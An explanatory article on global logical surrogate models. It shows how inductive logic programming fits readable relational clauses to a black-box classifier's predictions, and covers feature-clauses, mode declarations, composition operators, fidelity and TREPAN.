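# Global logical surrogate models: explaining a black-box classifier with relational rules

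## What a logical surrogate model is

A global logical surrogate is a set of readable if-then rules that reproduces, as closely as possible, the predictions of a classifier whose internal computation a person cannot follow. People build one to learn what a working classifier's predictions depend on. The method belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to make models understandable. The rules take their form from logic programming, and the method suits data about things that have parts, such as molecules and their atoms and bonds.

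Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, studied a typical case, a neural network that sorts chemical compounds into two classes. The network had learned from US National Cancer Institute measurements of the concentration at which each of thousands of compounds halves the growth of cancer cells. A chemist who enters a new compound gets only a class, with no ring or functional group identified as the reason. Srinivasan and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a second model, built from readable conditions on molecular structure, to predict the network's output. They did this by using the network's predictions as training labels in place of the true ones.

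The network here is a graph neural network, whose input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In the common design, which *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025) describes, atoms are nodes, bonds are edges, and each atom starts with a list of numbers that records properties such as its type and charge. The network then updates these lists in rounds of "message passing". In each round, a learned function computes a message $m_{ij}$ to atom $i$ from every neighbouring atom $j$. The network then combines the messages, usually by adding them up, $m_i = \sum_j m_{ij}$. *What drives performance in molecular MPNNs?* (2026) gives the reason for this choice, which is that a sum does not depend on the order of the atoms. A second learned function uses $m_i$ to update atom $i$'s list. After one round, the list reflects the atom's direct neighbours. After two, it also reflects atoms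 two bonds away, because the neighbours' lists already carried information from their own neighbours, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) explains. Finally, the network merges all the lists into one for the whole molecule and computes the class from it. Every step of this arithmetic can be written down, but nothing in training makes any single number in the final list correspond to "contains an amide group" or any other property chemists have a name for.

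### Black boxes and surrogates

A trained model of this kind is called a black-box classifier, or target model, and the readable model that imitates it is its surrogate. The explanation is post hoc: it is produced after training and leaves the black box unchanged, so the black box keeps its accuracy. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, contrast this with models that are explainable by design, such as a small decision tree, where the model and its explanation are the same object. With a surrogate there are two models, and a reader can learn about the black box from the surrogate only to the extent that the two agree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that post hoc explanations can mislead and that people can manipulate them.

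A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs of interest, while a local one covers only the neighbourhood of a single input. A chemist who asks why the network classified a particular compound as positive needs only a local surrogate, which can be very simple because it doesn't have to be accurate for compounds that look different. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network for a whole screening programme needs a global surrogate. This also answers the chemist's question, through whichever rule applies to the compound, but its rules must hold across the whole range of inputs.

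Builders of surrogates also differ in how much of the black box they use. Some only query it, feeding in inputs and recording the classes that come out. Others read its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. *From MLPs to Logic*, by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, gives the traditional names "pedagogical" for the first approach, "decompositional" for the second and "eclectic" for mixtures of the two. TREPAN, a 1995 program that fits a decision tree to a black box's outputs, is a well-known early example of the pedagogical approach. According to *From MLPs to Logic*, pedagogical methods scale better and work on any architecture, whereas decompositional methods give highly faithful rules but require heavy computation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, by Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), adds that querying remains possible when the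 black box's training data are no longer available, because the builder can generate new inputs.

Srinivasan and colleagues fitted their rules by querying the network, which also limits what a rule can be evidence for. Two networks can give the same class for every input but compute it quite differently, and no number of queries will distinguish them. A rule fitted by querying therefore describes which inputs get which class. Even beginning to determine whether anything inside the network corresponds to the rule requires examining the network's internals.

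### Fidelity and accuracy

The usual measure of a surrogate is its predictive fidelity, the share of inputs on which it and the black box give the same class. For a black box $f$, a surrogate $g$ and $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = g(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they do not. Accuracy has the same form, with the true label of $x_i$ in place of $f(x_i)$. It is easy to confuse the two, so here is an invented example with ten compounds.

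| Compound | True label | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active | active |
| 2 | active | active | active |
| 3 | active | active | active |
| 4 | active | inactive | inactive |
| 5 | active | active | inactive |
| 6 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 7 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 8 | inactive | active | active |
| 9 | inactive | active | active |
| 10 | inactive | inactive | inactive |

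The black box is wrong about compounds 4, 8 and 9, so its accuracy is 70%. The surrogate repeats all three mistakes and differs from the black box only on compound 5, so its fidelity is 90% and its accuracy is 60%. A surrogate is meant to reproduce the black box's predictions, including the wrong ones. A model that got all ten true labels right would have a fidelity of only 70%, and for compounds 4, 8 and 9 it would explain predictions that the black box never made.

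Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other a little. With two classes, if the black box errs on a share $e$ of inputs and the surrogate disagrees with it on a share $d$, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between $1-e-d$ and $1-|e-d|$. In the example, that range is 60% to 80%, and the surrogate in the table has an accuracy of 60%. If the one disagreement had been on compound 4 instead, the surrogate would have classified that compound correctly by accident and been more accurate than the black box.

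### An explanation as a definition

High fidelity alone does not make a model an explanation, since a copy of the neural network would have 100% fidelity. Fossemò and colleagues, whose black boxes predict which of two recipes a person will prefer, offer a definition that also limits complexity. They adapt it from Ribeiro's 2016 work on local explanations.

Let $f$ be the function that the black box computes on a space of inputs $X$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the class of candidate models, for instance all the sets of rules that one can write in some fixed vocabulary. Choose a region $A$ of $X$. Let $L(T, f, A)$ measure how badly a candidate $T$ matches $f$ on that region, and let $\Omega(T)$ measure how complex $T$ is, say by counting its rules. Then $T$ is an *approximation* of $f$ on $A$ if

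$$L(T,f,A) \;\le\; \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T',f,A) + \varepsilon,$$

which means that no candidate in the class beats it by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It is an *explanation* of $f$ on $A$ if, in addition, $\Omega(T) \le \kappa$ for some ceiling $\kappa$ on complexity. When $L$ is simply the share of inputs in $A$ on which the two models disagree, it equals one minus the predictive fidelity.

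The region $A$ determines whether an explanation is global or local. For a global explanation, $A$ is the part of the input space where people intend to use the black box, such as plausible drug compounds rather than all possible graphs. For a local explanation of an input $x^*$, $A$ is the set of all inputs within some distance $r$ of $x^*$.

The first condition compares $T$ only with the best model in $\mathcal{T}$, so it doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If no set of rules in the vocabulary agrees with the network on more than 70% of compounds, a set that reaches 70% counts as an approximation. Anyone who uses the definition therefore still has to report the fidelity.

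The definition is strict in another respect, because it compares each candidate with every model in $\mathcal{T}$, including those too complex to read. Suppose the best model has 40 rules and disagrees with the black box on 5% of inputs, while the best with ten rules or fewer disagrees on 15%. With $\varepsilon$ at five percentage points and $\kappa$ at ten rules, no model qualifies as an explanation, because the 40-rule model is too complex and every model within the limit trails it by at least ten points. The user must then either raise $\varepsilon$ and accept less agreement or raise $\kappa$ and read more rules, and the mathematics does not determine which is better.

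### Reading a clause

The standard teaching example for rules about objects with parts is a set of ten small drawings of trains, five heading east and five heading west. The task is to find a rule that tells them apart. Srinivasan and colleagues trace the problem to Michalski (1980), in *Pattern Recognition as Rule-Guided Inductive Inference*, though the same ten trains already appear in a 1977 paper by Michalski and Larson, according to the notes that accompany the data, Michalski and Stepp's *INDUCE Trains Data set* (1994). The trains have different numbers of cars, and the cars differ in length, shape, roof and load. One rule that separates the ten is:

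`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y)`

This is a clause. The arrow means "if", and the conclusion, or head, stands to its left. The conditions stand to its right and make up the body. Each condition is a literal, and a comma between two literals means "and". Capital letters are variables, which stand for objects that the clause does not name. X occurs in the head, and the clause makes its claim about every X. Y occurs only in the body, and there it means "there exists": some car or other has to meet the conditions. Written out in full, the clause is

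$$\forall X\,\big(\text{eastbound}(X) \leftarrow \exists Y\,(\text{has\_car}(X,Y) \wedge \text{short}(Y) \wedge \text{closed}(Y))\big),$$

or in English, "a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed". Michalski and Larson had found this rule in 1977, and in their notation it opens with the words "There exists a car1 such that".

The clause does not contain the information about which cars a train has, or which of them are short. That is the job of background knowledge, the facts and definitions that people supply. For two simplified trains it might read:

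```
has_car(t1, a).   long(a).    closed(a).
has_car(t1, b).   short(b).   closed(b).
has_car(t2, c).   short(c).
has_car(t2, d).   long(d).    closed(d).
```

To test the clause on t1, put t1 in place of X and look for a car to put in place of Y. Car a fails because it is long, but car b meets every condition, so the clause holds. For t2 the search fails. Car c is short, but no fact lists it as closed, and logic programs usually treat whatever the facts do not establish as false. Car d is closed and long. (Each clause thus gives a yes or a no for every train, which lets it serve as a feature.)

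Now compare a clause that looks almost the same:

`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), has_car(X,Z), short(Y), closed(Z)`

This clause requires a short car and a closed car, which need not be the same car, and it holds for both trains. The two clauses mention the same properties and differ only in whether those properties apply to one variable or two. Srinivasan and colleagues use the same two clause bodies in their introduction to the trains.

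That difference is awkward to express in a table with one row for each example and the same columns for all, which is the form of data most learning methods expect. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Trains* (1994) presents the trains in such a table. It has 33 columns, including five for each of cars two to five, with a dash wherever a train has no such car. No column records whether any car is both short and closed, so a learner has to find that pattern separately for each of these four cars.

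Turney, in *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming*, instead made columns that describe the whole train. He began with 28 properties that a car can have, such as an elliptical shape, and gave each a column for whether the train has a car with that property. Two such columns can both be "yes" when no single car has both properties, so he added 378 columns for pairs of properties in one car. He added another 784 for one kind of car in front of another, and nine for the train as a whole. The resulting 1,199 columns, for a set of toy drawings, still left out conditions on three properties of the same car. Those would have taken 3,276 more columns, whereas a clause needs only one more literal to express such a condition. Turney thought these extra columns weren't worth adding, because so few trains would meet the conditions and the pairs come close to expressing them. Molecules raise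 the same difficulty, since they vary in their number of atoms and no atom is naturally the first.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns clauses directly from facts like these. As Cropper and Dumančić explain in *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an ILP system takes background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. It searches for clauses that, together with the background knowledge, logically imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. The space of candidate clauses is infinite without restrictions, so the user has to narrow it, for instance by declaring in a mode language which relations a clause may use. Chemists were early users, and by 1992 King and colleagues had used an ILP system to produce readable rules about which of two drugs is more active.

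This procedure does not require the labels to be true. To build a surrogate, the positive examples are the trains that the black box classifies as eastbound, and the negative examples are the rest. The head `eastbound(X)` then means "the black box classifies X as eastbound", whether or not the train is actually eastbound.

A clause can fit all its examples and still be wrong. In an open letter of July 1994 (forwarded in Srinivasan, 1994), the AI researcher Donald Michie listed four rules that readers had proposed for Michalski's ten trains. One rule called a train eastbound if it has a short closed car, and another if it carries more than two kinds of load. Michie then added ten new trains, labelled by a secret rule, and all four proposals failed on the enlarged set. His readers had only the labels he chose to publish, whereas the builder of a surrogate can use the black box to label as many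 new trains as they like.

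## How relations are turned into feature-clauses

A rule-based surrogate rests on many separate conditions, such as "has a short car" or "contains an amide group". Srinivasan and colleagues write each condition as a clause of its own, which they call a feature-clause. It has the form

$$p(X) \leftarrow Body(X, Y).$$

X is the object to classify, for example a train or a molecule. The body is a list of literals whose relations come from the background knowledge. Y stands for all the other variables in the body, which are again read as "there exists". The name p is arbitrary, but it must not occur in the background knowledge, so that p(X) can only follow from the clause.

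Each feature-clause has a feature-function, which turns the clause into a number. For background knowledge $B$, a feature-clause $C$ and an object $a$,

$$f_{C,B}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } B \cup \{C\} \models p(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies". The value is 1 if the background knowledge and the clause together imply p(a), and 0 if they do not. The definition adds only one clause to $B$ at a time. If two clauses with the head p(X) stood in $B$ together, p(a) would follow from either of them, and the result would be an "or" of two features.

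Four clauses about trains will serve for the rest of the section:

```
C1:  p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y)
C2:  p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), closed(Y)
C3:  p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
C4:  p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z)
```

The two simplified trains are those of the previous section. Train t1 has a long closed car a and a short closed car b. Train t2 has a short open car c and a long closed car d. The feature-functions have these values:

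| Clause | In English | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | has a short car | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | has a closed car | 1 | 1 |
| C3 | has a short closed car | 1 | 0 |
| C4 | has a short car and a closed car | 1 | 1 |

As the previous section showed, no single car of t2 meets both of C3's conditions. C4 has two car variables, so on t2 there are four pairs to try: (c,c), (c,d), (d,c) and (d,d). Only (c,d) meets every condition. Since c and d are different cars, C4 would fail on t2, as C3 does, if it also required Y and Z to be the same car. Any train that satisfies C3 also satisfies C4, because Y and Z can stand for the same car.

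### Mode declarations

Nothing so far rules out a clause such as `p(X) ← short(X)`, which asks whether a whole train is a short car, or `p(X) ← short(Y)`, which asks whether there is a short car anywhere in the world. ILP users exclude such clauses with mode declarations, which Cropper and Dumančić describe as the most popular way of restricting what a learner may write. For the trains they might be:

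```
modeh(p(+train))
modeb(has_car(+train, -car))
modeb(short(+car))
modeb(closed(+car))
```

A `modeh` line describes the head of a clause, and a `modeb` line a literal that may occur in the body. The words train and car are types. Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar (2021) explain the signs, which go back to work by Stephen Muggleton in 1995, in *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*. A plus marks an input, a variable that must already have appeared in the head or as an output of an earlier literal. A minus marks an output, which may be a new variable. A # marks a constant, so `wheels(+car, #int)` would permit the literal `wheels(Y,3)`. The mode language is the set of all clauses that satisfy the declarations.

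Modes exclude sensible clauses as well as silly ones. In an example from Dash and colleagues, the declaration `parent(+person, -person)` allows `gparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)` but forbids `gparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Y), parent(Z,Y)`, because Z is an input in the last literal and no earlier literal introduces it. The forbidden clause is wrong as a definition of a grandparent. Its second condition, that Y has a parent Z, is meaningful, but under this declaration a clause can't go from a child to its parents. Modes also don't check whether a clause's conditions can all be true together. For example, `p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), open(Y), closed(Y)` has the right form, but no car is both open and closed.

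Users usually set a limit on variable depth too. The variable in the head has depth 0, a new variable that a literal links to it has depth 1, and so on. In the trains example, cars have depth 1 and their loads have depth 2, so with a limit of 1 no clause can include a load. Without a limit, a relation that links a car to the next car, or an atom to a neighbouring atom, would allow clauses of any length.

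To take clauses apart and put them together again, one must also be able to tell which literal introduces each variable. Three further restrictions guarantee this:

- Each relation has only one mode declaration. If the user could declare `next` both as `(+car, -car)` and as `(-car, +car)`, then `next(Y,Z)` might introduce either variable. A user who wants both directions can give the reverse relation its own name, such as `behind`.
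- No variable is an output of two literals in the same clause. Ordinary modes are looser here, since they let an output repeat a variable that has already appeared.
- Every literal in the body has at least one input. This connects each condition to X, directly or through other literals.

The ban on repeated outputs rules out `p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), next(Y,Z), has_car(X,Z)`, because both `next` and the second `has_car` have Z as an output. An equivalent clause is allowed if the last literal uses a new variable W and the condition W = Z is added. What follows relies mainly on equality.

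### Taking a clause apart

The modes give every clause a structure, its dependency-graph. The nodes are the clause's literals, including the head. An arrow runs from one literal to another if the first introduces a variable that the second takes as input. The head counts as introducing X. For C3 and C4 the arrows are:

```
C3:  p(X) → has_car(X,Y) → short(Y)
                         → closed(Y)

C4:  p(X) → has_car(X,Y) → short(Y)
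          → has_car(X,Z) → closed(Z)
```

C3 branches after its only `has_car` literal, and C4 branches at the head. In both graphs, the `short` and `closed` literals are the only sinks, meaning literals with no outgoing arrow.

Srinivasan and colleagues call a feature-clause M-simple if its dependency-graph has exactly one sink. (M stands for the set of mode declarations.) C1 and C2 are M-simple, and C3 and C4 are not. An M-simple clause need not be short, nor a single chain. With the declaration `in_front(+car, +car)`, the clause

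`p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), has_car(X,Z), in_front(Y,Z)`

has two branches that meet in one final condition, so it is M-simple as well.

Decomposing a clause means collecting, for each sink, every literal from which arrows lead to it, and making these literals a separate clause. For C3, the sink `short(Y)` gives C1 and the sink `closed(Y)` gives C2. The resulting set of M-simple clauses is a basis of the original clause. C4 has the same basis, apart from the names of variables, so a basis alone does not determine the original clause. It leaves out which variables in different pieces stood for the same thing.

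A longer clause shows how this works beyond the trains. Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, experimented with an artificial task about scenes of coloured pieces, for which one learned rule is equivalent to:

`p(X) ← piece(X,Y), blue(Y), size(Y,S), small(S), contact(Y,Z), red(Z)`

It requires a small blue piece that touches a red piece. Suppose that `size` leads from a piece to its size, and `contact` from a piece to one that touches it. The sinks are then `blue(Y)`, `small(S)` and `red(Z)`, and the basis has three members:

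```
p(X) ← piece(X,Y), blue(Y)
p(X) ← piece(X,Y), size(Y,S), small(S)
p(X) ← piece(X,Y), contact(Y,Z), red(Z)
```

Read separately, the clauses require a blue piece, a small piece, and a piece that touches a red one, and these could be three different pieces. The original rule required a single piece Y to meet all three conditions, and the decomposition drops that requirement.

### Putting clauses together

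Srinivasan and colleagues define two operators for building larger clauses. The operator $\rho_2$ takes two feature-clauses, renames their body variables so that the clauses share only X, and joins the bodies:

$$\rho_2:\quad p(X) \leftarrow Body_1(X,Y), \quad p(X) \leftarrow Body_2(X,Z) \;\;\longmapsto\;\; p(X) \leftarrow Body_1(X,Y),\, Body_2(X,Z).$$

The operator $\rho_1$ takes a single clause and adds an equality between two of its variables:

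$$\rho_1:\quad p(X) \leftarrow Body(X,Y) \;\;\longmapsto\;\; p(X) \leftarrow Body(X,Y),\, Y_i = Y_j.$$

Here $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ must have the same type. Two car variables can stand for the same car, but a car variable and a load variable cannot stand for the same thing.

C1 and C2 now yield "a short closed car" in two steps. The first is to apply $\rho_2$. Both clauses use the variable Y, so the operator renames Y in C2 to Z, and the result is C4:

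`p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z)`

Next, $\rho_1$ adds an equality between the two car variables:

`p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z), Y = Z`

This clause is equivalent to C3, though not identical to it. Y and Z must be the same car, so replacing Z with Y throughout and removing the duplicate literal `has_car(X,Y)` gives C3. For the scene of coloured pieces, the recipe uses $\rho_2$ twice to join the three basis clauses and $\rho_1$ twice to require that the blue piece, the small piece and the piece touching a red one are the same piece.

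Turney's table of trains, described in the previous section, illustrates how much listing the two operators avoid. Each car property he started from corresponds to an M-simple clause like C1. Turney made no columns for combinations of three properties in one car. With the two operators, a learner can construct any such combination in four steps, using each operator twice, without listing the others. The number of possible clauses is as large as before, but nobody has to write them all down before learning starts.

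### Why the two operators are enough

Three lemmas in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper establish that this recipe works for every feature-clause that the modes allow.

**Basis Lemma.** *Every feature-clause in the mode language has a basis of M-simple clauses, with at most as many members as the clause has sinks.*

A dependency-graph cannot contain a loop, because each literal takes its inputs only from literals before it. Following the arrows from any literal therefore leads to a sink, so every literal goes into at least one piece. Each piece contains everything that leads to its sink, so it includes a literal that introduces each input, and it is still in the mode language. It has only one sink, because every other literal in it has an arrow to another literal in the piece. There can be fewer pieces than sinks, because two sinks may give pieces that differ only in their variable names.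 For example, "a short car in front of a short car" has three sinks, but two of them give C1.

**Derivation Lemma.** *From the basis of a feature-clause, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_1$ can produce a clause equivalent to the original.*

To prove this, we join all the pieces with $\rho_2$, using a piece twice if two sinks gave the same one. The renaming leaves several copies of any variable that occurred in more than one piece. We then equate the copies with $\rho_1$, which takes $m-1$ equalities for a variable that occurred in $m$ pieces. If the original clause holds for some object, giving every copy of a variable the original variable's value makes the new clause hold too. Conversely, if the new clause holds, all copies of a variable have the same value, so replacing them with the original variable gives back the original body, with some literals repeated. The two clauses therefore have the same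 feature-function, whatever the background knowledge contains.

**Linear Derivation Lemma.** *The derivation can proceed in a line, so that each step extends the clause from the step before, either with one basis clause or with one equality.*

By this lemma, a derivation can start with any basis clause, add the others one at a time, and finish with the equalities. It never has to build several composite clauses separately and then merge them, because the order of conditions joined by "and" does not matter, and an equality can be added any time after both of its variables are present.

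Together the lemmas give a completeness result. A learner that has all the M-simple clauses and both operators can derive, up to equivalence, every feature-clause in the mode language. The result guarantees only that a derivation exists. Finding a clause that agrees well with a black box is a separate problem, which is hard if there are thousands of M-simple clauses and many pairs of variables to equate. The learner also cannot derive clauses that the modes exclude.

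### What a true clause implies about its parts

Both operators only add conditions, so if a composed clause is true of an object, every clause it was built from is also true of that object. For example, if "has a short closed car" is true of a train, so are "has a short car and a closed car", "has a short car" and "has a closed car". Someone reading an explanation can therefore infer the simpler clauses from the composed one without checking each against the train. Neural networks whose nodes carry such clauses, discussed in a later section, depend on the same property.

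The converse fails, and the feature-functions show which operator is responsible. For $\rho_2$ the relation is exact:

$$f_{\rho_2(C,D)}(a) = f_C(a) \cdot f_D(a).$$

The two bodies share only X, so one can look for the objects in one body without regard to those in the other. The joint clause holds if and only if both components do. For $\rho_1$ there is only an inequality,

$$f_{\rho_1(C)}(a) \le f_C(a),$$

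and t2 is a case where it is strict. C1, C2 and C4 are all true of t2, but the clause with Y = Z added is false. When a composed clause is false, then, its parts may tell the reader very little. If only $\rho_2$ went into the clause, at least one component must be false, and it identifies the missing condition. If $\rho_1$ went into it too, every component can be true, and what is missing is that they are true of the same car.

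### What ready-made features leave out

A simpler approach is to choose a list of features in advance and let the rules only combine them with "and". Such rules use $\rho_2$ alone. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that methods of this kind are incomplete, and the two trains prove it. C1 and C2 both have the value 1 on t1 and on t2, so any rule that uses only these two features gives the same output for both trains. But C3 is true of t1 and false of t2, so no such rule can be equivalent to it. Allowing "or" and "not" does not help, and neither would replacing the rule with a neural network of any size, because the two values do not record which car was short.

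Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, looked for rules to explain deep relational machines, which are neural networks whose inputs are ready-made relational features. Their introductory example starts from the rule that a train is eastbound if some car is both short and closed (C3). They then rewrite the rule as the conjunction of two features, having a short car and having a closed car (C4). The two rules are not equivalent, because a train can satisfy the conjunction with two different cars. Another example in the paper includes a train that has a long car and a closed car, but no car that is both. The features in that example include "has a long closed car", which has the value 0 for this train, so a rule can distinguish it from a train with a car that is both long and closed.

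This is the general remedy for a method without $\rho_1$, but it works only for combinations that someone thought to include. When a combination is missing, the surrogate's loss of agreement depends on the inputs. If nearly every train with a short car and a closed car also has a short closed car, C4 agrees with C3 almost everywhere. If many trains are like t2, a black box that responds to short closed cars will disagree with the best available conjunction on all of those trains.

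### What the vocabulary decides

Neither operator can introduce a new relation, apart from equality. Every other relation in a composed clause comes from one of the M-simple clauses, which take their relations from the background knowledge. A relation missing from the background knowledge therefore cannot appear in any explanation, however strongly the black box depends on it.

Suppose that a black box classifies trains as eastbound if they have a red car, and that the background knowledge contains predicates (relations or properties such as `short`) for length and roof but none for colour, so no clause can mention red. If red cars happen to be short in most of the available trains, the learner will find "has a short car" and agree with the black box on most inputs. The rule describes those inputs fairly well, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens if the cars are repainted.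 If colour is unrelated to any listed property, no clause will agree well with the black box, and the user can at least see from the low fidelity that there is a problem. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in the preprint of their paper on deep relational machines, give "inadequacies of the logical predicates available" as a reason why rules may fail to reproduce a network over all its inputs.

A relation's name can also mislead readers about its definition. In the chess problem on which Srinivasan and colleagues tested their method, the background knowledge included a relation `adj`, for "adjacent", which also holds when its two arguments are equal. A reader who sees `adj` applied to the files (columns) of two pieces will probably picture neighbouring files, but the pieces could also be on the same file. This misreading does not change how faithful the clause is, because the computer uses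 only the definition, but it leaves the reader with a wrong understanding of the clause.

A definition in the background knowledge can also determine whether a clause is readable, or whether it can be built at all. Dash and colleagues describe a molecule by its atoms and bonds, and the background knowledge adds rings and groups, so that benzene rings, fused rings and methyl groups each become a single literal. Without a ring definition, the operators can still build a clause for a path of six bonds that returns to its starting atom, by following bonds from atom to atom and then equating the last atom with the first. But if the facts list every bond in both directions, a path that goes back and forth along one bond three times also satisfies this clause. To describe a ring of six atoms, the clause must also require that the atoms are different. Neither operator can add that requirement, since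 $\rho_1$ adds only equalities, so the background knowledge has to include a relation for "different".

In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a learner performs without such relations. They represented nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush, as trains. Each card was a car, with its suit as the car's shape and its rank as the number of loads. The background knowledge had three relations, one for the cars of a train, one for a car's shape and one for its number of loads. Aleph, a well-known ILP program, found the correct rule for none of the nine hands.

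The obvious clause for one pair, for example, requires a card Y and a card Z of the same rank, but every hand satisfies it because Y and Z can be the same card. When Yu and colleagues gave each card a fixed position, so that different positions guaranteed different cards, Aleph learned six of the nine. Its definition of one pair then needed ten clauses, one for each pair of positions. A straight, five cards of consecutive rank, poses another problem without fixed positions because it also needs arithmetic on the ranks of different cards.

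Yu and colleagues then had large language models invent further relations from a few examples. For the hand "one pair", a model defined `has_duplicate_rank`, which required the two cards to differ, so Aleph needed only that one literal. Over seven models, the average success rate was 58%. It rose to 80% when Prolog, a logic programming language, ran each proposed definition on examples and returned the results to the model for revision, and to 73% when the models criticised their own proposals instead. The experiment covers only disguised poker hands, so the percentages are weak evidence about chemistry. The comparison with zero is still informative, because the learner and the examples were the same, and the missing relations account for most of the difference.

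Yang and colleagues go further by having language models draft the whole vocabulary from raw text, including the types and modes that experts normally write. One model proposes relations and another criticises them, for up to five rounds. A third model translates the text into facts, and an ILP program then searches for rules. On the scenes of coloured pieces, where the correct rules involve relations such as contact, this method was 77% to 81% accurate, depending on the language model. A method in which language models proposed and refined the rules themselves reached 47% to 60%. On a task about shoes, which needs only properties of single objects such as "leather", the second method did better, reaching 95% to 98%, compared with about 88% for the ILP method.

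These systems make a vocabulary easier to produce, but the explanations depend on it just as much. The critic in Yang and colleagues' system checks whether the proposed relations omit any concept that matters to the task. A surrogate needs a somewhat different check, because its vocabulary has to cover whatever the black box responds to. The user does not know in advance what that is, and it may be something that neither a chemist nor a language model would list as relevant to the task.

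## Labelling inputs with the black box and searching for clauses that fit

Once the vocabulary is set, fitting a surrogate takes four steps. The builder chooses a set of inputs, runs the black box on each to get its class, searches for clauses that cover the inputs of one class but not the other, and measures the clauses' agreement with the black box on fresh inputs. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, note that training on the black box's predictions instead of the true labels can bring the rules substantially closer to the black box.

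In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to decide whether a simulated car should stop or go, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. Apart from 2% noise, the training data followed a rule, which for an amber light was to stop between 10 and 80 metres away. They then ran the trained network on every colour at every distance from 0 to 100 metres, in one-metre steps. They kept the inputs on either side of each change in the output, along with the two ends of the range. At amber, the network changed from "go" to "stop" between 8 and 9 metres, and back to "go" between 78 and 79. A surrogate should have these limits, even though the original rule used 10 and 80.

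The rule-search program could not handle all the variables at once, so Paçacı and colleagues explained only the red-light case, using four labelled inputs. The program found a rule that fits these inputs, which is to stop if the distance is below 60 metres and go otherwise. The paper's English translation mistakenly swaps the two actions, so the car drives on when it is close to a red light.

Testing on fresh inputs takes little compute, so the sample can be large. With 100 test inputs and a fidelity of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 100}$, or three percentage points. With 10,000 inputs it is 0.3 points.

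### Choosing the inputs

The most obvious inputs to label are those in the black box's training data. They are realistic, but there may be few of them. The black box also tends to make fewer mistakes on them than on new data, so they provide too few examples of the mistakes that the surrogate ought to reproduce.

Sampling from the feature space can produce any number of inputs, but many random combinations of features don't correspond to anything real. A random graph of atoms and bonds is rarely a possible molecule, and rules fitted to such graphs may mostly describe how the network classifies impossible molecules.

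A builder can also concentrate on inputs near the boundary between the classes, where a small change would alter the prediction. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, did this for three networks that distinguish normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. For each network, Rabold fitted rules to the 50 positive and 50 negative images closest to the boundary. This requires the network's numerical output, since the predicted class alone doesn't show how close an image is to the boundary. Under one of the resulting rules, a face is normal if the nose is above the mouth and something else is above the nose. The rules matched the networks' predictions on 99.05% to 99.75% of images. The task is easy for rules, though, because every image has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, so the "something else" can only be an eye.

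### TREPAN

The idea of drawing queries during learning goes back to the 1990s. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem in which the network can label any input. Their program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applies this approach to decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of tests. Each internal node of a tree holds a test, and each leaf, where a path ends, holds a class.

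Ordinary tree learners run short of data as a tree grows. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets had 303 heart patients, and after four even splits each node would have only about 19 of them to use in choosing the next test. TREPAN gets more data by generating inputs and querying the network for their labels. It generates random inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to a node, drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated, before choosing each test.

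TREPAN decides which node $n$ to expand next by the score

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at this node and get the wrong class from the tree. A node that receives 10% of inputs with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, and therefore comes before a node that receives 40% with 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04. A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs there have the same class. In the experiments this meant 95% confidence that at least 95% of them did. The trees also had a limit of 15 internal nodes.

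The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree learner trained on the true labels. Accuracy and fidelity are measured on real examples held out from training.

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
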